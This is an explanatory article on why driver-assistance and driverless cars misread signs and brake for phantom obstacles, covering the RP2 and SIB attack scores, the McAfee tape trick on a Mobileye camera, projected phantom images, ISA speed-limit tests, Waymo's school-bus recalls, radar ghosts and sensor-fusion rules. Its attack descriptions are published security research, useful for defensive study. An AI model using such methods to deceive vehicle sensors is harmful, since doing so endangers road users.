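Now let q be the probability that a frame reports a sign where there is only, say, a red poster. The car avoids the error only if every frame gets the poster right:

probability of accepting a false sign = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With m = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the detector misses the real sign in nine frames out of ten and mistakes the poster for a sign in one frame out of ten. Over one second of video at 30 frames a second (n = 30), the chance that the car misses the real sign in every frame is 0.9^30 = 0.042, or about 4 percent. The chance that it accepts the poster as a sign in at least one frame is about 96 percent, even though the detector is right about the poster in nine frames out of ten.

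Both formulas assume that errors in different frames are independent, but they rarely are, since a branch or a sticker affects every frame. If all 30 frames were right or wrong together, the extra frames would change nothing, and the car would miss the real sign 90 percent of the time and accept the false one 10 percent of the time. Real error rates usually fall between these figures and the ones above.

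A designer can reduce false detections by making the car wait for several matching frames in a row. If it needs three, it accepts the false sign in the example only about 2.5 percent of the time. But it also accepts the real sign only 2.5 percent of the time, because the detector finds that sign in just one frame in ten. If a better detector finds the real sign in 80 percent of frames, the car will fail to see three in a row less than once in 10,000 approaches. Spatial memorization is therefore safe against false signs only if the detector is good enough for the designer to require more than one frame.

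Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning in two measures of attack success, but used stretches of road instead of frames. In the formulas below, d is the distance from which the detector normally picks up the sign, k is the number of equal stretches the researchers divide that distance into, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the car must detect a sign to store it in memory.

success in hiding a sign = product over all stretches of (success rate in the stretch)^(d / (k × v × t))

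success in faking a sign = 1 − product over all stretches of (1 − success rate in the stretch)^(d / (k × v × t))

The exponent is the number of chances the car gets to memorise a sign on each stretch. If an attack works half the time everywhere and the car gets five chances in all, hiding a sign succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5) and faking one about 97 percent. An ordinary average would give 50 percent for both.

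An attack can have a high average success rate and still fail because it does not work at some distances. Against the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It averaged 56.8 percent but scored only 6.6 percent on the new measure. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that fakes them. On detectors SIB was not designed for, the hiding version scored 12.4 percent and the faking version 64.2 percent.

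These scores depend heavily on t, and the parking tests showed only that one second is long enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a score of about 15 percent if t is one second and practically zero if t is a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second.

They suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed on real cars. It can't be the only reason, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the one car that failed has it. They also did not try faking attacks on the four cars, so their prediction that false signs are easier to produce is based on the formulas and on tests of research detectors. Experiments by Ma's group, in which false signs appeared on two production cars' displays, also support the prediction.

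### From a false reading to a change of speed

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published an experiment in which a misread sign changed a car's speed. It tested a Mobileye camera system that, by McAfee's count, was in more than 40 million vehicles. Business Insider reported that two McAfee researchers used two inches of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, then drove a 2016 Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control on. The camera read the limit as 85 mph, and the car started to accelerate. A 2016 Model S did the same.

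The cars' actual speed is less clear. The 50 mph in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between the two speed limits, and Fortune (2020) reported that the driver slowed the car safely. Fortune also reported that Mobileye's newest camera did not show the same weakness and that Tesla's latest cars apparently did not depend on reading signs. The experiment is evidence about one generation of equipment, which was already several years old.

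The camera's maker replied, in a statement printed in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" but will also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. This is a fair point about driverless cars, but it did not apply to the two Teslas, in which the cruise control acted on the camera's reading and the only check was the driver.

A false sign also doesn't have to be visible for long. *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (Schneier, 2020) describes how researchers inserted road signs into a few frames of video, as someone might on a hacked digital billboard. An image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled a Tesla, and one lasting an eighth of a second fooled a Mobileye driver-alert device. At 30 frames a second, those images would last about 13 and four frames. A vote among all the frames on the approach would reject such a brief image,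 so these systems must have accepted a sign on much less evidence.

Cars can misread ordinary scenes that nobody has tampered with. Videos that Tesla drivers posted in 2020 and 2021 show a car treating a restaurant's sign as a stop sign, another reacting to a stop sign pictured on a billboard, and a display showing a low yellow moon as an amber traffic light. A similar clip involves a lorry carrying traffic lights. In most of these cases, the detector found a real resemblance but missed the context, such as that the sign was an advertisement or the light was the moon. The clips are anecdotes without logs from the cars, and they don't show how often such errors happen.

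### Speed limits on European dashboards

The best figures on everyday sign errors come from Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns of speeding or limits the car's speed. The EU has required it in every new car sold since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to show the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance in a test on public roads, and for at least 80 percent of the distance on each of three types of road. After the car passes a sign, the system has two seconds to determine the new limit. According to Mobileye, the test drive is 400 kilometres long, with at least 15 percent of it at night.

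The requirement excludes most of the conditions that make classifiers fail. It covers only undamaged, uncovered signs that are in the car's unobstructed view for at least one second, and it does not apply in blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three approved cars for just over 4,500 miles. It used two measures of accuracy: the official one, which is the share of distance driven with the right speed limit displayed, and the share of speed limit changes after which the car displayed the right limit. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three cars.

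| Car | Correct over distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Measuring errors by distance understates how often a car gets a new speed limit wrong, because it can show the right limit for many miles between changes. The BMW was wrong at 9.7 percent of changes but over only 1.6 percent of the distance. If every error began at a change, the BMW's average error lasted about a sixth of the average stretch between changes. The same calculation gives about a third for the MG. Errors at the changes matter more to the driver because that is when the car needs to adjust its speed.

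Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that the errors include speed limit changes that a system missed as well as those it got wrong, and the limit on the display may come from a map. The MG's figure therefore does not mean that its camera misread a quarter of all signs. Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors, so such delays don't explain the result. The sample of three cars is small, and Thatcham estimates that their systems make up about 10 percent of those in new cars.

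All three cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that this can cause harsh braking or acceleration if adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposed a simple filter that rejects any reading outside a country's list of legal limits. The filter would have removed all of these readings, but it can't catch a 30 mph reading in a 60 mph zone.

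The EU rules reduce the effect of a wrong speed limit. When ISA slows the car itself, it may do so by no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. At that rate, a car doing 70 mph takes about nine seconds to drop to a false 10 mph limit. An attentive driver and the traffic behind have time to react, although a car slowing to 10 mph on a motorway is still dangerous.

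Drivers can also switch the system off for the rest of the journey, and Thatcham believes repeated errors lead them to do so. It has called for approval tests that count changes in the speed limit. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 percent, which only the BMW reached.

### What maps correct and what they add

A camera alone could not determine every speed limit, even if it read every sign perfectly. More than 60 percent of European speed limits are implicit, according to the map company HERE, as quoted by Sensors and Systems. No sign gives the number, so the driver has to know, for example, that the urban limit starts at a town's name board. HERE sells maps for this purpose and so has an interest in the figure, but the EU rules also accept map data as a source.

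A car can also use a map to reject a bad reading. If the map lists 35 mph for a road, a camera reading of 85 mph is suspicious. The car can also reject a stop sign pictured on a motorway billboard if the map shows no junction there.

The map can also be wrong. The speed limit may have changed since the last survey, or roadworks may have temporary signs. EU rules require manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for seven years, but the system has to remain reliable for 14. Owners may have to pay for updates after the first seven years, and if they don't, their maps will become increasingly outdated. Satellite positioning errors can also place a car on a slip road when it is on the motorway beside it, so the system uses the wrong limit even if the map is correct.

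Suppose, using invented figures, that the camera is wrong at 5 percent of limit changes and the map at 3 percent, independently of each other. Both are wrong at only 0.15 percent of changes, so comparing them exposes nearly every error. But exactly one is wrong at 7.7 percent of changes, and the comparison doesn't show which. It is the camera in about five of every eight such cases. Always trusting the map would ignore the roadworks, and always trusting the camera would leave the error at the altered 35 mph sign uncorrected. A better rule takes the circumstances into account, for instance by trusting the camera more when it also detects traffic cones.

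The MG ZS came last in the Thatcham results, even though Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, describes the hybrid version as combining map limits with live camera images to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and had trouble with LED signs, whose limits can change within minutes.

Crowd-sourced maps are built from other cars' camera data, so if many cars with the same software misread the same faded sign, the error can enter the map. The map would then seem to confirm each car's misreading, and the independence in the example above would no longer hold.

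### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

School buses in the US have a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off and red lights flash. Maps can't include this sign because it applies only while the bus is stopped there, so a driverless car has to recognise the signal and respond to it on the spot.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had a software fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025).

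Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and afterwards it sometimes misclassified the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it on. On this account, the car had responded to the bus correctly, and the fault lay in prediction and planning rather than in reading signs. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had installed a fix in all the cars by 17 November.

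CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four more incidents in Austin between the update and late January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 in all by then, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count begins three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so if any of the nine happened that spring, that release does not explain those incidents.

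The most detailed case is from 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and both arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it.

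This case doesn't fit the explanation in the recall. The software had evidently not established whether the signals were active, even in clear weather and daylight, which suggests a perception problem. But the car responded safely by stopping and asking a person, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district met in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", which also hints that perception was part of the problem. Such data would be useful if the cars had trouble recognising the lights, though collecting it could equally have been a precaution.

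Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than people do, and its safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Human drivers encounter far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have made a difference, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before it, and NHTSA had much longer to collect cases afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to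 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents, and for most of them the public record does not show whether the cars misread the bus's signals or recognised them and drove on.

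## Why sensors report obstacles that are not there

A car may brake on an empty road when there is nothing in view that a driver would call an obstacle. It brakes because its software has used radar echoes, camera images or laser pulses to place an obstacle in its lane, close enough to require braking. Each type of sensor measures some quantities directly, and the software infers the rest. False obstacles often come from errors in the inferred quantities.

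### What a radar echo contains

To turn the delay of an echo into a distance, the radar has to allow for the wave covering the distance twice, at the speed of light, c:

distance = c × delay / 2

A radar echo from a stalled car 100 metres ahead arrives after about 0.67 millionths of a second. *RadarXFormer* (2026), a paper on combining radar and camera data, explains that car radars typically measure this delay with a continuous signal whose frequency keeps changing. If the frequency is rising, the echo has a slightly lower frequency than the signal going out at that moment, and the radar calculates the delay from the difference.

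The closing speed comes from the shift in the echo's frequency, known as the Doppler effect:

frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × transmitted frequency / c

Car radar commonly operates at 77 gigahertz. When a car approaches a stationary object at 80 km/h, the echo returns at a frequency about 11,400 hertz higher. The radar measures speed directly from this shift, whereas a camera system has to compare several frames to estimate it.

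All stationary objects straight ahead produce the same Doppler shift. A stalled car, a drink can, a bridge and a sign gantry all approach at 22 metres per second if that is the car's own speed. Closing speed can therefore distinguish a moving car from the scenery, but not a stalled car. Objects to the side close slightly more slowly, but at 5 degrees off the car's course the difference is less than half a percent.

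Conventional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row, so they measure the angle to the left or right but can't resolve height. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), a review of decades of experience with car radar, identifies this as the reason it is hard to tell an obstacle from a structure the car can drive under, such as a bridge. At 100 metres, a bridge 4.5 metres above the radar is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal. If the car is climbing towards a crest with the bridge beyond it, the radar may point straight at the bridge.

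More training data would not solve this problem. Bridges are common on motorways, so they are hardly out-of-distribution inputs. A network trained on a million bridges would still have no information about their height if the radar did not measure it.

Software can sometimes work out an object's height from the radar echo. Scholtes and Eckstein describe a method using the part of the echo that bounces off the road. This part travels further than the direct echo by roughly 2 × radar height × object height / distance, and the two strengthen or weaken each other depending on whether they arrive in step. Suppose the radar is half a metre above the road and the car drives from 100 metres away to 50. For a bridge 5 metres up, the path difference grows by 5 centimetres, or 13 wavelengths, so the echo gets stronger and weaker about 13 times. For the rear of a car half a metre up, this happens about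 once. Driving those 50 metres at 80 km/h takes more than two seconds, which is a long time to wait for the comparison if the object is a stalled car.

Radar can also mistake harmless objects on the ground for obstacles, because the strength of an echo depends on material, shape and angle as well as size. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla explained that the bottom of a drink can may look like "a large and dangerous object" to radar. The filing published by NHTSA for a recall of 30,812 Toyota Avalon and Lexus ES cars from 2015 describes a radar-based system that could interpret a steel joint or plate in the road as an object, depending on how the car was tilted relative to the surface.

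Scholtes and Eckstein also cite recorded drives by comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. Overhead structures caused two of the ten cases in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted and the driver did not. A metal plate and a plastic container on the road each caused an unneeded stop or slowdown. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but it shows that cars do brake for such objects.

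### Why radar systems ignored stalled cars

The usual remedy was to ignore anything the sensor had not detected moving. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, radar detects stationary objects well, but the software often ignores them so that the car doesn't brake for bridges. It makes an exception for objects it has already tracked in motion, such as a car ahead that slows to a halt. It may therefore never treat a car that broke down before coming into radar range as an obstacle.

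Relaxing the filter that removes stationary objects helps a car detect more stopped vehicles, but it also causes more false detections of bridges. Owner's manuals describe these limits. The Volvo manual that Scholtes and Eckstein examined excluded slow and standing vehicles from what the function could detect. Tesla's warned that the car might not respond to a stationary vehicle, especially above 80 km/h when the vehicle in front moves aside and reveals it. Polestar's *Radar sensor limitations* warns that detection gets much worse when the vehicle ahead is travelling at a very different speed. Suzuki's manual for the Baleno says the radar may miss stopped vehicles and may also mistake a footbridge, an overpass or a road sign for a vehicle.

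Tesla tried to get around this trade-off in 2016. Its cars had carried radar since October 2014 to supplement the camera, and a software update made it a primary sensor with its own processing channel, according to the company announcement that Electrek reprinted. The updated system compared radar snapshots taken ten times a second to build a three-dimensional picture, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk upgrades radar steering for Tesla* reported. Tesla also planned to identify harmless objects from its customers' driving, according to the text in Gizmodo Australia. At first, the cars would only record where stationary objects were and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. Once several cars had passed an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of objects to ignore.

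A list of known bridges prevents many false alarms, but it doesn't help with a gantry that went up last week. It can also make the system miss a car stalled directly under a listed bridge, because the car's echo comes from almost the same place as the bridge's.

False braking can be specific to one location. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (August 2025) warned owners about an overpass near Louisville, where a feature found only on the southbound carriageway could cause trucks with the Detroit Assurance system to brake. The company advised drivers to avoid the overpass or, failing that, to use the far-right lane, and asked the state to fix the road. Its engineers believed that other makers' systems were probably also affected.

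The road explains only part of the problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) compares two makes of braking system on the same truck models from the same years. OnGuard had a significantly lower claim rate than Detroit Assurance, but NHTSA does not say why. OnGuard may identify objects better, or it may respond to fewer of them, and complaints about false braking don't show which.

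Newer radars supply the missing height measurement by adding antennas in the vertical direction. Engineers call them 4D because they measure distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and closing speed. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research up to August 2026. These radars still return far fewer points than lidar, and the accuracy of their height measurements depends on the antenna and its calibration. The software also discards echoes that do not stand out enough from the background, so a weak echo from a real object may be removed before any neural network processes it.

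Wu and colleagues also note that radars differ in antenna layout and signal processing, so a network trained on one radar model may learn that model's peculiarities. If a carmaker then changes radar supplier, the network could receive unfamiliar data even on a familiar road.

### Echoes that take a detour

The distance formula is correct only if the wave travels straight to the object and back. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) models three indirect paths that produce ghosts, which are detections whose position and speed match no real object.

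One kind of radar ghost appears when the wave reflects off the car ahead, bounces off the radar's own car, and reflects off the car ahead again before returning to the radar. This path is twice as long as usual, so the ghost appears at twice the distance and twice the closing speed of the real car. The time to collision is the same for both, which makes this ghost less harmful than it sounds.

A guardrail or concrete wall can also act as a mirror, so a real vehicle appears a second time on the far side of it. On a straight road the copy is outside the lane, but on a bend it could appear where the software expects the car to go. The third indirect path runs under the body of a car or truck and can give a wrong distance, although Scholtes and Eckstein point out that the same path sometimes reveals a vehicle hidden behind another.

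Persistent ghosts are the hardest to remove. Kopp and colleagues single out those that appear in groups or at similar places in several consecutive measurements, because tracking software would treat the repetition as confirmation that the object is real. They check detections against the geometry of the three detours, and report that this typically finds a large part of the clutter and wrongly discards only a few real detections. Scholtes and Eckstein describe a similar problem with guardrail posts, which a radar detects again and again, so the software may interpret them as one object moving at the car's own speed.

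### The Paccar recall

In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because their radar software could place a real vehicle in the wrong lane. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the software did not save its settings correctly and reverted to a default for how the radar was mounted. The trucks could then brake for stationary or slow objects in the lane to their left. Faster traffic in that lane would not trigger braking even if the software misplaced it, because the truck would not be closing on it.

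Land Line describes the default as one that assumes the radar sits farther to the left than it does. A sideways offset can't be the whole explanation, because it would shift every object to the left, away from the truck's path. A wrong mounting angle fits the symptom better:

sideways error = distance × sin(error in angle)

If the assumed direction is wrong by 2 degrees (an invented figure), an object 30 metres away appears about a metre from its true position. At 100 metres the error is 3.5 metres, nearly the width of an American motorway lane. A car stopped in the left lane would appear directly ahead when the truck is far away, then appear to shift back into its own lane as the truck gets closer, perhaps after the brakes have come on. The same error would make a car in the truck's path appear shifted towards the right-hand lane, so a fault of this type could also cause a missed detection.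 The recall concerns only unintended braking.

Paccar estimates that 0.1 percent of the recalled trucks, or about six, have the fault. By 4 November it had received eight warranty claims and eight reports, with no injuries, so the estimate looks low unless some trucks account for more than one claim or report.

Ford recalled 33,481 F-150 pickups in 2015 for a similar problem with their adaptive cruise control. Work Truck's *Ford Recalls F-150 Pickups for Unexpected Braking* (2015) reports that when a pickup passed a large, highly reflective truck, the radar could place that truck in the pickup's own lane. In both recalls the radar had detected a solid object, so checking only whether the object existed would not have caught the error.

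### How a camera judges distance

Since a camera image contains no distances, software has to infer them. With a single camera, it can use the size of a familiar object:

distance = focal length × real width / width in the image

A camera with a 60-degree view across 1,920 pixels has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, so a car 1.8 metres wide covers 30 pixels at 100 metres. A half-size picture of a car at 50 metres also covers 30 pixels, so the formula gives 100 metres for both.

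Another cue is the point where an object meets the road. On a flat road, the further below the horizon this point appears, the closer the object is:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the point where a car 100 metres away touches the ground appears 23 pixels below the horizon. If a bump then tilts the camera up by half a degree, the point moves down by more than 14 pixels in the image. Unless the software corrects for the tilt, the formula gives the car's distance as 62 metres.

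Neural networks that estimate distance learn their own mix of visual cues. *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) found that one network relied on an object's vertical position in the image and ignored its apparent size. The network could judge the distance of unfamiliar obstacles, but only if there was a strong edge where they met the ground. A sharp shadow across the lane creates such an edge without an obstacle, which suggests how a shadow could mislead a car. However, the study examined one research network and doesn't show that this happens in any particular car model.

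Two cameras side by side allow a direct calculation, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift between the images

When the two cameras in a stereo vision system are 20 centimetres apart, a car 100 metres away shifts by only 3.3 pixels between their images. A half-pixel error in measuring that shift can put the estimated distance anywhere between 87 and 118 metres. Stereo vision is much more accurate at short range, where it can show that a dark patch lies flat on the road. It can also make errors with repeating patterns such as railings, because the software may match a bar in one image with the neighbouring bar in the other.

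Software can calculate the time to collision without knowing the distance, by dividing the object's width in the image by the rate at which that width grows. The stalled car at 100 metres is 30 pixels wide and grows by 6.7 pixels per second, which gives 4.5 seconds. But at 30 frames per second, it grows by less than a quarter of a pixel per frame, so the software needs many frames to estimate the time reliably.

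### Shadows, tunnel mouths and flat pictures

A system that predicts collisions by checking whether an object grows in the camera image can mistake a shadow on the road for an obstacle. The car is approaching the shadow, so the shadow grows at the same rate as a solid object in the same place. The software has to recognise that the shadow has no height, which is difficult at long range. Tar patches and painted markings cause the same problem. A picture of a cyclist on the back of a van, however, stays the same size while the car follows at a steady distance, so the system predicts no collision.

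A camera set for daylight records a tunnel mouth as a dark area with hard edges. Spray from a lorry forms a pale, shifting mass that hides the road and may have the outline of a solid object. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reported in August 2026 that a car had braked to a standstill as it approached a motorway tunnel. It said that systems mistake shadows and the edges of tunnels and overpasses for obstacles, but the cause in that case was only presumed.

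Drivers who blame shadows for false braking may be mistaken, because they can't see what the system detected. Land Line mentions truck drivers who told NHTSA that shadows had set off their brakes. The shadow of an overpass lies close to the overpass, so if the truck has radar, braking caused by an echo from the overpass would look the same from the cab.

Researchers have also created flat obstacles on purpose. Nassi and colleagues (2020), who made the split-second road signs, projected images of people and vehicles onto roads and other surfaces, and driver-assistance systems of the time treated some of them as real. A Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian even though its forward radar should have detected nothing there. The group proposed checking whether a detected object has plausible depth, lighting, surface and surroundings.

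A depth check depends on an accurate depth estimate. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng et al., 2022) showed that a printed patch on a vehicle could make a network misjudge the vehicle's distance. If the same camera supplies both the detection and the check, one misleading pattern may cause both to fail.

### Lidar's false returns

Lidar times laser pulses as radar times radio waves, but its beam is narrow enough to measure height well, so a bridge rarely looks like a stalled car. Its false returns come mostly from things in the light's path, such as exhaust on a cold morning, thick spray and heavy rain. These scatter light back to the sensor, and a dense cloud can resemble a solid object. Many sensors record more than one echo per pulse, which helps distinguish a cloud from a solid object because light that passes through the cloud also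 returns from whatever is behind it. Glass and wet roads can act as mirrors and produce copies of real objects in the wrong place.

This weather affects radar less. Scholtes and Eckstein found that fog and dust have little or no effect on it, although heavy rain shortens its range. They list spray as a possible cause of false radar detections, but cite a trial in which the droplets were too small to matter.

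### When one sensor reports an object and another does not

After aligning the sensors' detections in space and time, the fusion software matches those that appear to come from the same object. Suppose the radar detects something at 82 metres and the camera detects a car at 95 metres in nearly the same direction. If the software allows only small differences, it records two objects, each detected by one sensor. If it allows large ones, it may pair the radar echo of a bridge with a car driving under it. *A Survey of Deep Learning Based Radar and Vision Fusion* (2024) calls accurate matching between 4D radar points and images a significant challenge, so some apparent disagreements between sensors are matching errors.

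When sensors disagree about an object, the simplest rules are to brake if any sensor reports it or to brake only if all of them do. The table uses invented error rates for a clear stretch of road with something that could confuse the sensors, and for a real stalled car. It assumes the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | False obstacle on the clear road | Stalled car missed |
|---|---|---|
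| Radar alone | 1% | 5% |
| Camera alone | 2% | 10% |
| Brake if either reports an object | 2.98% | 0.5% |
| Brake only if both report it | 0.02% | 14.5% |

A system that requires both sensors to agree reports almost no false obstacles, but it misses almost one stalled car in seven. A system that accepts a report from either sensor misses one in 200, but it brakes for nonexistent obstacles more often than it would with either sensor alone. The golf cart required agreement, with its camera confirming each radar detection. Tesla's 2016 plan let radar alone start braking, at least when the braking was gentle, "even if the camera doesn't notice the object ahead", in the words Gizmodo Australia reprinted.

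The table underestimates how often the radar and camera both report a false obstacle, because it assumes their errors are independent. A bridge that reflects the radar signal also casts a shadow, which the camera can mistake for an obstacle. If the camera reports an obstacle in half of the cases where the radar wrongly does, both report a false obstacle 0.5 percent of the time, 25 times as often as in the table.

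A more flexible method weighs each report by how much it should change the estimated probability of an obstacle. Suppose the odds of an obstacle are 1 to 1,000 before any report. The radar detects 95 percent of real obstacles and gives a false report 1 percent of the time when there is none, so a radar report multiplies the odds by 95. The camera detects 90 percent and gives a false report 2 percent of the time, so if it also reports the object, the odds are multiplied by another 45 and the probability of an obstacle reaches 81 percent. If the camera reports nothing, the probability is only about 1 percent.

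A camera's failure to detect an obstacle should count for less when its view is poor. If glare makes the camera miss 60 percent of real obstacles, the same radar detection leaves a 5 to 6 percent probability that the obstacle is real. The software therefore needs an estimate of each sensor's current reliability and a threshold for how likely an obstacle must be before the car brakes.

Many recent designs merge the data before either sensor has produced a list of objects. Wu and colleagues describe systems that use the radar's map of occupied space to guide the depth estimate in the camera image. They also describe a lidar and radar system that adjusts when bad weather affects the two sensors unequally. Merging the data early can prevent some disagreements between sensors, but the network still has to resolve the rest, using learned weights instead of a fixed rule.

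### The dispute over cameras alone

In mid-2021 Tesla stopped using radar in new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America and relied on cameras. Elon Musk had argued that when radar and vision disagree, the software has to use one or the other, and that vision is far more precise. If the camera is nearly always right in such conflicts, a radar that reports every bridge as an obstacle mainly adds false alarms. Roads are also designed for people, who drive by sight.

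Waymo and other companies that combine cameras with radar and lidar give more weight to cases in which the camera fails. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog and darkness, and lidar can show that a shadow is flat. These companies treat disagreement between sensors as useful information that a camera-only car doesn't have. The conventional radar that Tesla removed is also a weak test of sensor fusion in general, because it could not measure height and newer radars can.

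Tesla owners began reporting unexpected braking in large numbers in November 2021. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed its investigation in June 2026, NHTSA wrote that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition from a radar-vision fusion system to vision-only". Many drivers said their cars had braked on sunny, fast roads with shadows on them and no vehicle ahead. The investigation also covered 2021 cars built with radar, before the change. In the cars built without radar, a radar echo from a bridge could not have caused the braking, so a shadow is a more credible cause there than in the truck drivers' accounts. The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and Tesla's supervised driving functions, which NHTSA treats separately from AEB.

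This is reasonable evidence that the change made false braking worse for a time, but weaker evidence against cameras themselves, because Tesla replaced a mature system with new software the same day it dropped radar. NHTSA also notes that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of its own investigation, any of which could have prompted more owners to report. Scholtes and Eckstein also cite a 2019 survey in which owners of Teslas with radar reported phantom braking at overhead structures.

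Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and complaints later fell to a few dozen a year without Tesla restoring radar to these models. Better software probably explains some of the decline, although owners may also have got used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it. For a fair comparison, testers would need to drive cars with and without radar on the same roads, using equally mature software, and count both the false activations per mile and the real obstacles each version missed. Complaints about phantom braking do not cover missed obstacles.

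## When a detection is enough to trigger the brakes

An obstacle in the car's path does not by itself justify hard braking, because drivers routinely close in on other vehicles and nearly always brake or steer in time. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) therefore needs a rule based on how likely the obstacle is to exist, how little time is left, and what the driver may still do.

### The last moment to brake

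Time to collision is the usual measure of urgency, but it doesn't show how hard the car has to brake, because that also depends on speed. For a stationary obstacle:

needed deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance) = speed / (2 × time to collision)

A car travelling at 40 km/h, two seconds from a collision, can stop in time with moderate braking of 2.8 metres per second squared (m/s²). At 80 km/h it needs twice that deceleration. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) divides the needed deceleration by the most the brakes can deliver, a ratio called the brake threat number. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that braking can no longer prevent the collision when this number is above 1. The table gives the values for a car approaching a stalled car at 80 km/h, with brakes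 that can deliver 9 m/s².

| Time to collision | Distance | Deceleration needed | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 111 m | 2.2 m/s² | 0.25 |
| 3 s | 67 m | 3.7 m/s² | 0.41 |
| 2 s | 44 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0.62 |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | 7.4 m/s² | 0.82 |
| 1.25 s | 28 m | 8.9 m/s² | 0.99 |
| 1 s | 22 m | 11.1 m/s² | 1.23 |

Real brakes also take time to respond. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), a study by the car-parts maker Bosch, uses a delay of 0.12 seconds before the brakes act and another 0.2 seconds for deceleration to reach 9 m/s². With a half-metre safety gap, the car needs about 33 metres to stop, so the last moment to brake is about 1.5 seconds before the collision would happen.

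Their emergency brake acts only when several conditions hold at once. The car's own sensors must have detected the other vehicle, and the software must predict a frontal crash less than 1.25 seconds away. It must also be the last moment to brake and too late for the driver to steer clear, and the car must not be accelerating at more than 1 m/s².

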